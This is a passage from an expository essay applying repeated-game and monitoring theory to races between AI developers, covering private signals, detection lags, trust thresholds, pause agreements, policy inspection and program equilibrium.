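The alarm in the example meets only the first condition. It is equally likely to sound whichever developer races, so any available punishment hurts both. False alarms keep happening, and each one destroys value. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) makes this point with a prisoner's dilemma whose public signal is either high or low. However patient the players are, they stay a fixed distance short of full cooperation. With the alarm above, developers who don't randomise can average at most about 3.86 each.

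If the signal also gave some indication of who had raced, the likely culprit could transfer something of value to the other side, and the punishment wouldn't have to be wasteful. Real cartels have found ways to do this. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) cites research by Harrington and Skrzypacz on the citric acid, lysine and vitamin cartels, whose members went to great lengths to share sales figures and used sales between firms to move profits from one member to another. AI developers could in principle make similar transfers of computing power or customers, though competition authorities would certainly scrutinize them.

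The number of developers also matters. If developers can see only an aggregate, such as the price of advanced chips, one developer among many barely affects it. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pai, Roth and Ullman, 2018) shows that when no single player's conduct can change the probabilities of the signals by much, every equilibrium of the repeated game consists of choices close to equilibria of the game played once. In a prisoner's dilemma, that means racing or something near it. A handful of frontier laboratories may be few enough to escape this result, but an agreement covering hundreds of developers and monitored only through industry totals would not escape it. The result is less of a problem in a coordination game, because joint restraint is already an equilibrium of the game played once.

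### Why private signals are harder

A's analyst reports only to A, so the analyst's alarm is a private signal. This creates a problem for deterrence, however accurate the analyst is.

Suppose both developers in the prisoner's dilemma plan to hold back until they hear an alarm, and then to race. A hears one. A is certain that B was following the plan, so A knows the alarm is false. B doesn't know that A heard it, and will most likely keep holding back if A ignores it. If A races, B's analyst will probably notice, and B will start racing too. A had enough reason to hold back before the alarm, and the alarm hasn't changed A's beliefs about B, so A should ignore it. But B can work this out, and if B expects A to ignore alarms, B can race with impunity, so the plan can't sustain restraint.

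A would race after a public alarm because it would know that B was about to race, but it would not know this after a private alarm. Theorists have found two main ways around this problem, and both involve randomising.

#### Belief-based strategies

Tadashi Sekiguchi showed in 1997 that a little doubt about the rival can restore deterrence. His construction goes roughly like this:

1. At the start, each developer chooses at random between two plans. It either races forever, or restrains until its first alarm and races from then on.
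2. Because the rival may have been racing from the start, an alarm is now real evidence.
3. A developer that hears an alarm concludes that the rival is probably racing, or soon will be, and races too.
4. A developer that has heard nothing concludes that the rival is probably still restraining, and keeps restraining.
5. The starting odds are set so that both plans look equally good at the outset, which makes each developer willing to choose at random.

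Given the alarm figures, if B starts on the second plan with probability 0.95, A's confidence that B will restrain next month is 0.89 after one quiet month. Over further quiet months it drifts down to about 0.87 and stays there, because B might have heard a false alarm of its own at any time. A single alarm after that lowers it to 0.41.

The strategy brings players close to full cooperation when signals are accurate enough. In 2002, V. Bhaskar and Ichiro Obara extended the approach by making each player's plan depend only on that player's current belief. They showed that players could come close to the efficient outcome in any prisoner's dilemma with sufficiently accurate signals.

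The construction is delicate, though, because A has to know the error rates and B's starting odds to form the right belief. It can also fail if developers are too patient. A very patient developer would rather overlook an alarm than risk losing a long future of joint restraint, so alarms stop deterring violations. As Aoyagi and colleagues explain, theorists get around this by splitting the game into several interleaved ones, so that play in any round depends only on what happened several rounds earlier. Companies seem unlikely to do that.

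The random choice at the start is easier to defend than it looks because, as Aoyagi and colleagues note, it can represent a population of opponents who follow different plans. An AI developer doesn't have to choose at random if its rivals are already unsure which plan it will follow. Some distrust of this kind may even help deterrence, because it gives every developer a reason to take warning signs seriously.

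#### Belief-free strategies

In separate papers published in 2002, Michele Piccione, and Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki, instead looked for strategies that don't require a player to guess what the rival has seen.

In Ely and Välimäki's version each developer is in one of two states, restraining or racing. Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 0, 5 and 2, assume that each month's private signal is right 90% of the time, and let each developer value next month at 90% of this month. The strategy is then:

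1. Start by restraining. After a good signal, keep restraining.
2. After a bad signal, switch to racing with a probability of about 9%, and otherwise carry on.
3. While racing, keep racing after a bad signal.
4. After a good signal, go back to restraint with a probability of about 17%.

These odds make the other developer, A, indifferent between restraining and racing. If B is restraining, A gains 1 by racing for a month but loses the same amount on average because B becomes more likely to switch to racing. If B is racing, A loses 2 by restraining for a month but regains the same amount on average because B becomes more likely to return to restraint. A is indifferent in both cases, so it does not need to know which state B is in.

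The cost of the noise is surprisingly low. Iwasaki, Sekiguchi and colleagues (2016), in *Repeated multimarket contact with observation errors*, give formulas for the average payoff and for the patience that the strategy requires. These developers average 3.88 a month, and the patience they need depends on how good the signals are:

| Chance that a signal is right | Average payoff from a start in joint restraint | Lowest weight on next month that works |
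|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3.94 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 3.88 | 0.61 |
| 0.80 | 3.67 | 0.77 |
| 0.72 | 3.36 | 0.98 |
| 0.70 | fails | none |

In 2005, Ely, Johannes Hörner and Wojciech Olszewski worked out what strategies of this kind can achieve in general. They found that the prisoner's dilemma is unusually favourable. In most other games, such strategies can't support a full folk theorem, even as the noise vanishes.

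Relying on indifference is also the approach's weakness, because A has no positive reason to follow its part of the strategy, and B's chance of punishing a bad signal has to fit A's patience exactly. If A valued next month at 95% instead of 90%, the right chance would be about 4%. If B kept punishing at 9%, A would strictly prefer always to restrain, and B would race once it realised that A never punished. Cavounidis and colleagues generalise the problem by asking which equilibria hold up for every sufficiently high degree of patience, so that players don't need to know the exact figure. In the prisoner's dilemma with private signals whose errors are independent, the only such equilibrium is racing in every period.

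That is a demanding test, and the proof does not allow for communication between the players. Still, nobody knows how heavily a rival laboratory discounts the future, and its discount rate may change whenever it needs to raise money. It would be unwise to rely on private monitoring alone to deter a developer that gains by racing.

The two developers in the running example don't need these mechanisms, because neither gains by racing alone. Private alarms are dangerous to them only if one doubts that the other is willing to restrain itself, or is unsure how the other interprets its own alarms.

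### Nearly shared signals and talk

Most evidence about AI developers falls between public and private. A news report about a large training run reaches every laboratory, but each laboratory's experts may interpret it differently. George Mailath and Stephen Morris studied such almost-public monitoring in 2002. They showed that an equilibrium based on public signals still holds when players see slightly different signals, if everyone's behaviour depends only on a limited stretch of recent history. Rules that let a signal affect behaviour indefinitely, such as racing forever after the first alarm, often fail however small the differences are.

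Suppose an alarming report appears in one month out of ten, and each developer has a 2% chance of misreading the news, either missing the report or seeing one that isn't there. If A thinks there has been an alarm, it can be 83% sure that B thinks so too. If A thinks there hasn't, it can be 98% sure that B agrees. Under a rule of racing for one month after an alarm, both figures are well above what A needs to act on its own reading in the running example. If the two do disagree, the confusion need not last beyond that month. Under a rule of racing forever, a misreading from three years ago would still matter, so A would have to keep considering whether B had ever made one.

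This favours agreements with short, fixed responses that reset automatically. A fixed length also lets each developer know when to expect the other to resume restraint.

Talking is the other way to share private evidence. McLean, Obara and Postlewaite (2024), in *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication*, study players who act, see private signals and then all send public messages at the same time. Because everyone sees the messages, everyone's later behaviour can depend on them. The two conditions for public signals now apply to the messages, which together must reveal that somebody deviated and who it was.

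The players must also want to report truthfully, which is hard to arrange with only two developers. If A's report of an alarm leads to a month of joint racing, A is worse off for reporting it and may prefer to say nothing. Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima had earlier found a solution for three or more players. The group judges each player on what the others report, so a player's own message doesn't affect its future. C then loses nothing by reporting honestly on A and B, but it gains nothing either. McLean and colleagues use a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which any deviation in action or message that changes what happens next lowers the player's payoff by at least some fixed amount. Small mistakes about payoffs therefore don't upset the arrangement. They give conditions under which patient players can still reach the full range of outcomes.

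Aumann's objection also applies to talk in the coordination game, since a developer that is secretly racing would gladly report that nothing is wrong. But a message from B that it has seen something alarming may be more credible. If the alarm is false, A benefits from hearing about it before B acts, and a willing B benefits from giving A the chance to explain. Cartels seem to value this sort of exchange. Aoyagi and colleagues cite a survey by Levenstein and Suslow, which found that industry associations and joint sales agencies helped cartels by collecting and circulating information.

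### How people cope with noise

People in laboratory experiments sustain restraint fairly well under private noise, even though the theory makes it look nearly impossible. Most of the evidence comes from repeated prisoner's dilemmas, so it is more relevant to deterrence than to coordination.

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) reports an experiment in which 384 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma at Harvard. After each round, a pair had a 7/8 chance of continuing, and in the main treatments the computer had a 1/8 chance of reversing a player's intended choice. Players saw their partner's actual move but not the intended one. They cooperated 49% to 61% of the time when the payoffs allowed an equilibrium with cooperation, and 32% when they didn't.

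Noise made people much more lenient. In the treatments that could support cooperation, players kept cooperating after their partner's first defection 63% to 77% of the time, compared with 13% to 42% in games without errors. Many waited for two or three defections before retaliating. The successful strategies in these treatments didn't punish a first defection. At the most favourable payoffs, overall cooperation was 78% with no errors, 82% when one move in sixteen went wrong, and 59% when one in eight did, so leniency could not fully offset the higher error rate. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports that a team led by Camerer successfully replicated the study in 2016.

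All the players in that experiment saw the same moves. Aoyagi and colleagues, whose article appeared in a journal in 2019, compared different kinds of monitoring directly. They had 206 people at New York University play a prisoner's dilemma that ended after each round with probability 0.1. One group saw their partner's choices exactly. A second group saw signals that were wrong 10% of the time, with both players seeing both signals. In the third, each player saw only the signal about the other. The expected payoffs were the same throughout. These are the results from the last four games of each session, apart from the estimated share of lenient strategies:

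| | Exact | Noisy and public | Noisy and private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Both players made the same choice | 72% | 71% | 66% |
| Share of players using a lenient strategy | 33% | 48% | 51% |

People with private signals cooperated as much as people who saw everything. After the first round, their choices matched about 12 percentage points more often than independent choices would have. They were not using the simplest belief-free strategies, which imply that players should react less to the last signal when monitoring is exact than when it is noisy. Over all rounds, players reacted more when it was exact. One popular strategy with private signals, which about a fifth of players seem to have used, was to keep a running count of good and bad signals and cooperate while the count wasn't negative.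 This resembles what A does in the alarm example, where a quiet month can offset a bad one.

These results are encouraging, but the players faced easier conditions than AI developers would. They knew the error rate, and after each game they saw the full history of both sides' choices and signals, so they could learn how often an alarm had been false, which developers may never find out. Between a fifth and a third of the players in every treatment also seem to have defected throughout, and a developer that faces such a rival can't move on to another after ten rounds, as the players did.

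Larger groups find it harder to sustain cooperation. Aoyagi and colleagues describe an experiment by Duffy and Ochs in which people changed partners every round within a group of 6 or 14. Each player saw what its current partner did but not what happened in other pairs. In theory, the groups could have sustained cooperation, because a defection would spread and eventually hurt whoever started it. They didn't, although fixed pairs playing the same game did cooperate. Several laboratories that each watch only one or two others could also struggle to sustain cooperation.

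People's choices alone don't show whether they hold back because they expect others to. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel therefore asked players in repeated prisoner's dilemmas how likely they thought their partner was to cooperate. The stated beliefs were mostly accurate. Players who used different strategies held different beliefs, and their strategies mostly made sense given those beliefs. This supports the idea that expectations drive restraint. But the players could see each other's past choices exactly, so the study doesn't show how strongly they would have reacted to a false alarm.

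## Late detection and distrust in a race that risks disaster

An analyst's alarm about a rival may be false, but even completely reliable news can arrive too late. A developer that stops first falls behind and remains exposed to the danger until its rival learns that it has stopped and does the same. If that news travels slowly, the developer may prefer not to stop at all.

Fudenberg and Koh analyse this problem in *Racing to Ruin*. In their model, two firms improve their technology at the same constant speed, and each decides when to stop. Stopping is permanent. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster may end both firms' profits for good, and the risk depends only on how advanced the leading firm's technology is. Once both firms have stopped, the risk disappears and both keep earning profits from the technology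 they have built.

The clearest numbers come from a version of the model with four constant rates:

- α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit (0.5 in the paper's figures).
- β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers its profit (0.25).
- λ is the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes while anyone is racing (1).
- r is the rate at which firms discount future profit (0.1).

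The paper does not specify the unit of time. If the unit is a year, a hazard of 1 means a 63% chance of disaster during a year of racing.

These rates also determine which game the firms are playing. If both race, their profits grow at α − β, so both would rather stop together if λ is above 0.25. If only one races, its profits grow at α, so it would rather stop too only if λ is above 0.5. The firms are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma when λ is between 0.25 and 0.5, and in a coordination game when λ is above 0.5.

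### Why instant observation caps the race

In the running example, the developers choose at the same time. Suppose instead that A can stop racing permanently, and that B sees this before deciding. B then gets 4 by restraining and 3 by racing, so it restrains, and A gets 4 instead of 2. Joint racing is therefore no longer an equilibrium.

The same reasoning applies to Fudenberg and Koh's race when the hazard grows with the technology. At some level of technology, which they call the ceiling, further progress stops being worth the risk to a firm even if its rival stands still. When firms see each other's stops immediately, neither goes past the ceiling:

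1. If one firm has already stopped, the other stops at the ceiling at the latest.
2. If both firms reach the ceiling, either can stop and be sure that the other will see it and stop too.
3. Stopping together there is worth more than continuing, so a firm that planned to continue would do better to stop.

The argument also works with more than two firms. A firm only has to believe that its rivals would respond sensibly if it stopped, and doesn't have to predict whether any of them will stop first.

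Even so, disaster can be likely before the firms reach the ceiling. In one of the paper's examples, the firms compete for shares of a market, the market's value to a firm grows at a rate of 0.3 with the firm's own technology, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. If the firms always split the market evenly, the ceiling comes after about 1 unit of time, and the chance of a disaster by then is 22%. If their shares depend moderately on who is ahead, the ceiling comes after about 3.5 units, and the chance of disaster is 78%. In this second case, a firm whose rival stayed at its starting level of technology would stop after about 1.9 units, with a 44% chance of disaster. In every equilibrium, the firms stop somewhere between that point and the ceiling, and in at least one, both go all the way to the ceiling.

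### How fast the news has to travel

Now suppose a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random detection lag. The detection rate, ω, is one divided by the average lag, so a rate of 2 means an average lag of half a unit of time. News of a stop is never false, but a firm that has received no news can't be sure whether its rival is still racing or has just stopped.

With the four constant rates, it is fairly easy to calculate when stopping first is worthwhile. These payoffs are multiples of a firm's current profit:

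- If both firms race forever, each gets 1/(r + λ − α + β), which is 1.18. Discounting and the risk of disaster reduce the value of future profit, as does the rival's progress, while the firm's own progress raises it.
- If A stops and B never does, A gets 1/(r + λ + β), which is 0.74, because it has given up its own growth.
- If both stop now, each gets 1/r, which is 10.
- If A stops and B follows as soon as it finds out, A gets (1 + ω/r)/(ω + r + λ + β). This rises from 0.74 towards 10 as the news gets faster.

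Stopping first is as good as endless racing when the last of these equals 1/(r + λ − α + β). Solving for ω gives a minimum detection rate of rα/(λ − α + β). With the paper's values, the minimum is 0.05/0.75, or 1/15.

At slower rates, racing forever is an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. Each firm keeps going because it expects the other to keep going and to notice a stop too late. The firms could still have stopped together, so the outcome depends on their expectations, as in the running example. At any rate above 1/15, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping.

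A rate of 1/15 is very easy to meet, since it means an average lag of 15 units in a race that lasts an average of only one unit before disaster. If A stops, B has only a 1 in 16 chance of finding out before disaster, but that is enough because a joint stop is worth so much more than a race. Slow news alone is therefore a serious obstacle only if it is extremely slow or racing is much less dangerous than in this example. The minimum rate rises with α and r and falls with λ and β, so firms that gain more from progress or care less about the future need faster news.

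The August version of the paper also assumes that r is greater than α − β, which is false for the values in its figures, where r is 0.1 and α − β is 0.25. The result of 1/15 still holds. The assumption would keep the value of endless joint racing finite even without a disaster, but here the hazard already keeps it finite, because r + λ − α + β is positive, at 0.85.

#### Waiting for the other firm to stop first

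Faster news creates a new temptation to wait, because a firm would rather stop second than first. Suppose the unit of time is a year and news takes a month to arrive on average. A firm that stops first gets a payoff of 9.06, while a firm that keeps racing until it learns that its rival has stopped gets 9.60.

The firms are like two people each waiting for the other to give in, but neither firm can gain by waiting long. Racing together lowers each firm's payoff by about 7.5 per year compared with stopping together immediately, so 26 days of it cancel the whole advantage of stopping second. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when monitoring is fast enough, the firms' expected overshoot of the ceiling is of the same order as the detection lag. Their general bound is cautious, since with these values it applies only if the average lag is less than about 20 days.

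### Rivals that might never stop

So far, each firm knows that the other is willing to stop under the right conditions. Fudenberg and Koh then add the possibility that either firm is a type that never stops. This makes the outcome depend on each firm's trust in the other. Their July draft also calls this trust, while the August version calls it perceived rationality.

Willing firms can now coordinate by stopping together on a date both expect, or by one stopping first and relying on the other to follow when it finds out. Each way needs a different amount of trust, calculated with the same comparison of two losses that gave the belief threshold in the running example. The calculation is easiest with odds, meaning the probability that the rival is willing divided by the probability that it isn't.

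If a firm stops but its rival never will, the firm gets 0.74 instead of 1.18, a loss of 0.44. Suppose the detection rate is 0.5.

**Stopping together.** If A expects a willing B to stop today, A can either stop too or race on until it has proof that B has stopped. If B is willing, stopping today gets A 10, while waiting for proof gets it (1 + ω/r)/(ω + r + λ − α), which is 5.45. Waiting therefore loses 4.55 if B is willing, and it saves 0.44 if B isn't. A should stop today if the odds that B is willing are at least 0.44/4.55, or 0.096, which corresponds to a trust of about 9%.

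If A expects even a willing B to race until it sees A stop, then stopping first gets A 3.24 if B is willing, compared with 1.18 for racing forever. The gain is 2.07, so for stopping first to be worthwhile, the odds that B is willing must be at least 0.44/2.07, or 0.21, which is a trust of about 17%.

At this detection rate, there are three possibilities:

- If trust is below 9%, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
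- If trust is between 9% and 17%, immediate stopping by willing firms and endless racing are both equilibria.
- If trust is above 17%, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium outcome that the firms can be sure to reach. The probability that two willing firms race forever is at most the square of 0.21 divided by the odds. At 50% trust, that is about 4%.

Firms in the middle range are in the same position as the two developers in the running example. Each would be willing to stop if it expected the other to stop at the same time, but neither trusts the other enough to stop first.

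#### Why faster news can make things worse

Faster detection makes it less risky to stop first, because a willing rival follows sooner. But it also makes it cheaper to wait for proof, so a firm needs more trust before it will join a simultaneous stop. The two trust thresholds therefore move in opposite directions. This table takes the unit of time to be a year:

| Average detection lag | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
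|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 7% | 30% |
| 2 years | 9% | 17% |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% |
| 6 months | 18% | 8% |
| 1 month | 52% | 5% |
| 1 week | 82% | 5% |

Two willing firms with trust odds of 0.09, or a trust of about 8%, can stop together while the detection rate is below about 0.43, which means an average lag of more than 2.3 years. Above that rate, each would rather wait for proof, so a simultaneous stop is no longer an equilibrium. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the rate reaches about 1.79, an average lag of less than seven months. Between those two rates, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Shortening the average lag from three years to one would therefore remove the only way these firms had to stop.

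This reversal happens only when trust is between about 7% and 12%, using the paper's values. Outside that range, faster news either helps or makes no difference to whether willing firms have some way to stop. The table also suggests that a developer that wants a pause, and knows its rivals will quickly see it stop, may do better to go first than to insist that everyone stop on the same day. With a one-week lag, a synchronised pause needs 82% trust, but going first needs only 5%.

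However, the guarantee at high trust covers only pairs in which both firms are willing. If each firm has an independent 50% chance of being willing, both are willing only a quarter of the time. In every other case, at least one firm races until disaster strikes. Coordination can keep two willing firms from racing out of mistaken distrust, but it can't stop a firm that is unwilling.

### If the danger is lower, or outlasts the race

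The trust thresholds are low because the example is so dangerous. A firm gives up little by stopping when a race would probably kill its profits anyway. With a detection rate of 1 and the other values unchanged, a lower hazard makes a big difference:

| Hazard, λ | Minimum detection rate | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 12% | 11% |
| 0.6 | 0.14 | 58% | 25% |
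| 0.52 | 0.19 | 90% | 33% |

As the hazard falls towards 0.5, a firm has less reason to hurry when its rival has stopped, so it loses almost nothing by waiting for proof. At a hazard of 0.6, the range of distrust in which faster news can first destroy and then restore coordination rises to between 34% and 42%, which is more plausible for real competitors than 8%.

Below 0.5, a firm keeps racing even when it knows that its rival has stopped. If the unit of time is a year, the firm's own progress raises its profit by about 65% a year, and it would accept an annual chance of disaster of up to 39% in return. This high tolerance for risk follows from the assumption that a disaster costs the firm only its future profits.

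The model also assumes that the danger ends when development does. This fits the risk of a disaster during the training of a new system, but not the continuing danger of a powerful system in use. In an appendix, Fudenberg and Koh let the danger stay at its highest level after both firms have stopped. A firm whose rival has stopped then weighs the growth of its profit against the extra permanent danger that further progress would create.

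Danger that persists after development stops can make firms more cautious or remove their reason to stop. If the hazard is constant, neither progress nor stopping changes the danger, so the firm never stops. If the hazard grows with the technology, the result depends on how fast. With α at 0.5 and r at 0.1, a firm never stops if the hazard grows at a rate of 0.4. If it grows at a rate of 1, the firm stops when the hazard reaches 0.1, rather than at the 0.5 at which it would stop if the danger ended with development.

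In another appendix, each additional racer adds to the hazard. This doesn't lower the general bound on the race, because the bound comes from what the last active firm would do, and that firm faces only the danger it creates itself.

The assumption that stopping is permanent may matter most, because a real developer can restart. Fudenberg and Koh defend it by arguing that rebuilding teams and infrastructure may be very expensive, and they leave restarting to future work. If firms could restart cheaply, a stop would be weaker evidence of lasting restraint, so a rival might hesitate to follow. But stopping first would also be less risky, because a firm whose rival didn't follow could rejoin the race, though from further behind.

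### Slowing down instead of stopping

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms change speed at any time, from a full pause to racing at the maximum. They also add a safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations. The threshold advances at a fixed rate g, slower than a racing firm. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, the hazard grows with the distance between them, and a pause doesn't remove the danger until the threshold catches up.

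Firms can therefore advance together exactly as fast as safety allows, which was impossible in *Racing to Ruin*. With the same profit rates, their profits then grow at g(α − β) without danger, whereas racing makes them grow at α − β with danger. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, firms that start level with safety prefer joint pacing to racing once the hazard exceeds (1 − g)(α − β). When α − β is 0.25 and safety advances at half the maximum speed, this value is 0.125, half the hazard at which they would prefer to stop together for good. When safety advances at 80% of the maximum speed, it is 0.05.

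Even if both firms prefer pacing, it may not be an equilibrium, because either could pull ahead. In the equilibrium the paper calls pacing, a firm that falls behind races until it catches up, and the leader pauses when it is far enough above the safety threshold. A firm that breaks away can therefore expect its rival to chase it. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium, but lasting joint pacing from a level start is not. In an intermediate range, racing and pacing are both equilibria. When the hazard is high, pacing is an equilibrium, but unconditional racing is not.

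Faster safety progress and greater patience both make pacing easier to sustain. But in a version where the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, even safety progress almost as fast as the maximum development speed doesn't eliminate the racing equilibrium, so developers may still race because they expect others to.

The firms in the main model see each other's capabilities at all times. In an extension, a new capability stays hidden inside the firm for a fixed lag and becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when the firm deploys it. Fudenberg and Koh find that a longer lag makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. If pacing means half speed and the lag is six months, a firm that secretly races will be three months of full-speed work ahead by the time its rival sees any evidence.

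The two papers therefore concern different delays. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms learn late that a rival has stopped, and the delay hurts the firm that restrains first. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms learn late that a rival has broken away, and the delay rewards the firm that cheats. Developers who can show that they have stopped may still be unable to show that they haven't secretly started again.

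### A pause that gets harder to protect

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies secret advances during a pause agreed between two countries. Both countries gain from the pause, because it lowers the risk of catastrophe and saves development costs without changing their relative positions. Yet each has an incentive to advance secretly. So, unlike in the running example, confidence that the other will hold back is not enough to make either country hold back. Monitoring has to deter secret advances by revealing them early enough for the other country to restart and recover its position.

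The time available to detect cheating shrinks during the pause, even if both countries comply. They stop developing more capable systems, but their computing power keeps growing, so a country that cheats later can advance faster. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months and the follower starts six months behind the leader. At the start, the follower gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. This source of progress disappears as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had halted. If it began secretly advancing after two years of pause, it would need only 5.74 months.

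A shorter response time means that the countries need more monitoring to deter cheating, and at some point the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to them. In the example this happens when the follower could catch up in 6.89 months, which is 18.9 months into the pause. Changing the terms moves that date:

| Terms of the agreement | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|
| Baseline | month 18.9 |
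| Both countries also do verified, matched safety research | month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | it can't start |

None of these dates comes close to the five-year pause in Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project under which the United States and China would halt frontier development from 2035 to 2040. But Gan assumes the inputs for a scenario rather than estimating them. The example also holds the leader's response time fixed at 12 months, and if that shrinks too, the agreement may fail earlier. Gan solves the game for one review date at a time, which leaves open whether countries that expect the agreement to end would start preparing sooner. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium throughout.

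Restraint by the leader alone can raise the total risk. In Gan's example, a monthly limit on risk lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the global chance of one if the follower keeps racing. The limit slows the leader mostly in the late stages, when the follower can catch up at a dangerously high level of capability.

The amount of monitoring needed to deter a rival also depends on how strong the rival is. A follower that was still six months behind but had the leader's computing power would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A leader that didn't know which kind of follower it faced would need the larger amount to be safe.

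Emery-Xu, Park and Trager studied uncertainty of this kind in a 2024 model of races between countries. According to Gan, they calculate how much safety each country chooses under different assumptions about what it knows of the others' capabilities, and examine how uncertainty and the decisiveness of winning affect the risk. In the early model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing others' capabilities raised the risk. In Gan's setting, reliable evidence that a follower is weak would make an agreement easier to protect, while evidence that it is strong might show that no workable agreement exists.

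## Checking a rival's policy instead of its conduct

The monitoring in Gan's example detects a country's secret advance only after it has begun. A developer would prefer to know beforehand what its rival will do, which requires examining something other than the rival's conduct.

Suppose developer A learns that its rival B hasn't started a large training run this year. A has learned about B's conduct but not its policy, meaning the rule that connects what B learns to what B then does. B might be willing to hold back for as long as A does, or it might just be waiting for a delivery of chips. A might also want to know what B believes, since even a B that is willing to hold back will race if it doubts A enough.

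A rival's conduct is usually easier to check than its policy or its beliefs, though the answer often comes late. Beliefs are the hardest to check because executives can claim to expect anything, but spending sometimes reveals them. A company that leases its spare computing power to a customer for six months probably isn't expecting a race. A policy can exist in writing or in software before anyone acts on it, so a rival that can read it may still have time to respond. Some policies also make beliefs matter less. If developer B's rule is to stop once an inspector confirms that developer A has stopped, A doesn't need to know how confident B feels, as it would if B's rule were to hold back while it remained confident in A.

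### Beliefs that racing never tests

Past conduct is a poor guide to what a rival would do in a situation that has never come up. Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, defined an equilibrium in which players can remain wrong about such situations. Each player makes the best choice given its beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens. Its beliefs about what would have happened otherwise can stay wrong because it never sees anything that would correct them.

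Suppose A can stop first and B will see it. B would follow, but A thinks there is only a 30% chance of that, so it expects a payoff of 1.2 from stopping and 2 from racing. A therefore races, B races too, and A's mistake goes uncorrected as long as both keep racing. This isn't a Nash equilibrium, since A would do better by stopping, given that B would follow.

*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) calls false beliefs of this kind "superstitions". Knowing the rival's payoffs can dispel them, so *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) develops a stricter version of the equilibrium in which players use what they know about one another's payoffs. If A knew that B had the payoffs of the running example, it could work out that B would follow. But a developer that distrusts its rival is usually unsure of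 the rival's payoffs.

False beliefs about a rival are harder to correct when both developers are racing than when both are restraining themselves. Under mutual restraint, B's conduct tests A's belief that B will restrain every day. But if both are racing, A never sees how B would respond to restraint, so A can keep believing that B would never reciprocate even if that is false.

A could run the test itself by pausing for a month. If B needs that month to notice, A gets 0 instead of 2. If B then follows, A gains 2 in every later month. At a 30% chance that B follows, the trial is worthwhile if joint restraint would last at least four months, provided that A can go back to racing with no lasting damage if B doesn't follow. At a 5% chance, joint restraint would have to last more than 20 months. A developer that deeply distrusts its rival is therefore less likely to run the test and find out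 if it is mistaken. Reading B's policy would give A the same information without the pause.

### An imperfect check

Real inspections are imperfect. Suppose A examines B's internal rules and interviews its staff, and a restraining rival passes this check with probability 0.9 and a racing one with probability 0.1. Among 100 rivals, of which 20 are restraining and 80 are racing, 18 restraining rivals and 8 racing ones pass. A rival that passes is therefore 69% likely to restrain, just above the belief threshold of 2/3. A pass is enough to reach that threshold only if A's prior belief that B is restraining is at least 2/11, or about 0.18.

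B will probably want to check A as well. If B restrains only when A passes, there is a 10% chance that a willing B wrongly fails A and races. A therefore has to be 74% sure that B is willing after B passes, which requires a prior of about 0.24. Even if both are willing, there is an 18% chance that exactly one of them wrongly fails the other and races while the other restrains.

Publishing both results would fix this. If both developers see both results and restrain only when both have passed, neither ends up restraining alone because of a mistake it couldn't see, and the limit falls back to 0.18. They still restrain together only 81% of the time, but otherwise both race, which is less bad for a willing developer than restraining alone.

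A racer has a good reason to prepare for the check. It gets 3 instead of 2 if A restrains, so raising its chance of passing from 0.1 to 0.5 is worth 0.4 to it. A willing rival still passes 90% of the time here:

| Chance that a racer passes | Prior A needs if only A checks | Prior A needs if each checks the other privately |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
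| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

The last figure is higher than the 0.67 that A would need with no check. A weak check with private results can therefore make restraint slightly harder, because it creates false failures on both sides and screens out few racers. If racers pass as often as everyone else, both developers should ignore the result.

A check on a rival's policy is easy to game if it looks at the policy's wording instead of what the policy does. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, described an example to Filan (2026) in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. About a decade ago, people entered computer programs in a prisoner's dilemma tournament where each program could read its opponent's code. Many programs only checked whether the opponent's code contained a particular word. As Oesterheld remembers it, the winning program contained the right words and defected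 anyway.

### Programs that read each other

That tournament was a version of a game that theorists have studied since the 1980s. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gave the standard account. Each player submits a program, a computer runs all the programs, and each program can read the others before it chooses. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player would gain by submitting a different one.

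Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, joint restraint gives each developer 4, joint racing gives each 2, and racing alone gives 5. If both developers submit this program, each gets 4. If one submits anything else, the other's program races, so the developer that deviated gets at most 2. Joint restraint is therefore an equilibrium of a game played once, with no monitoring and no later punishment.

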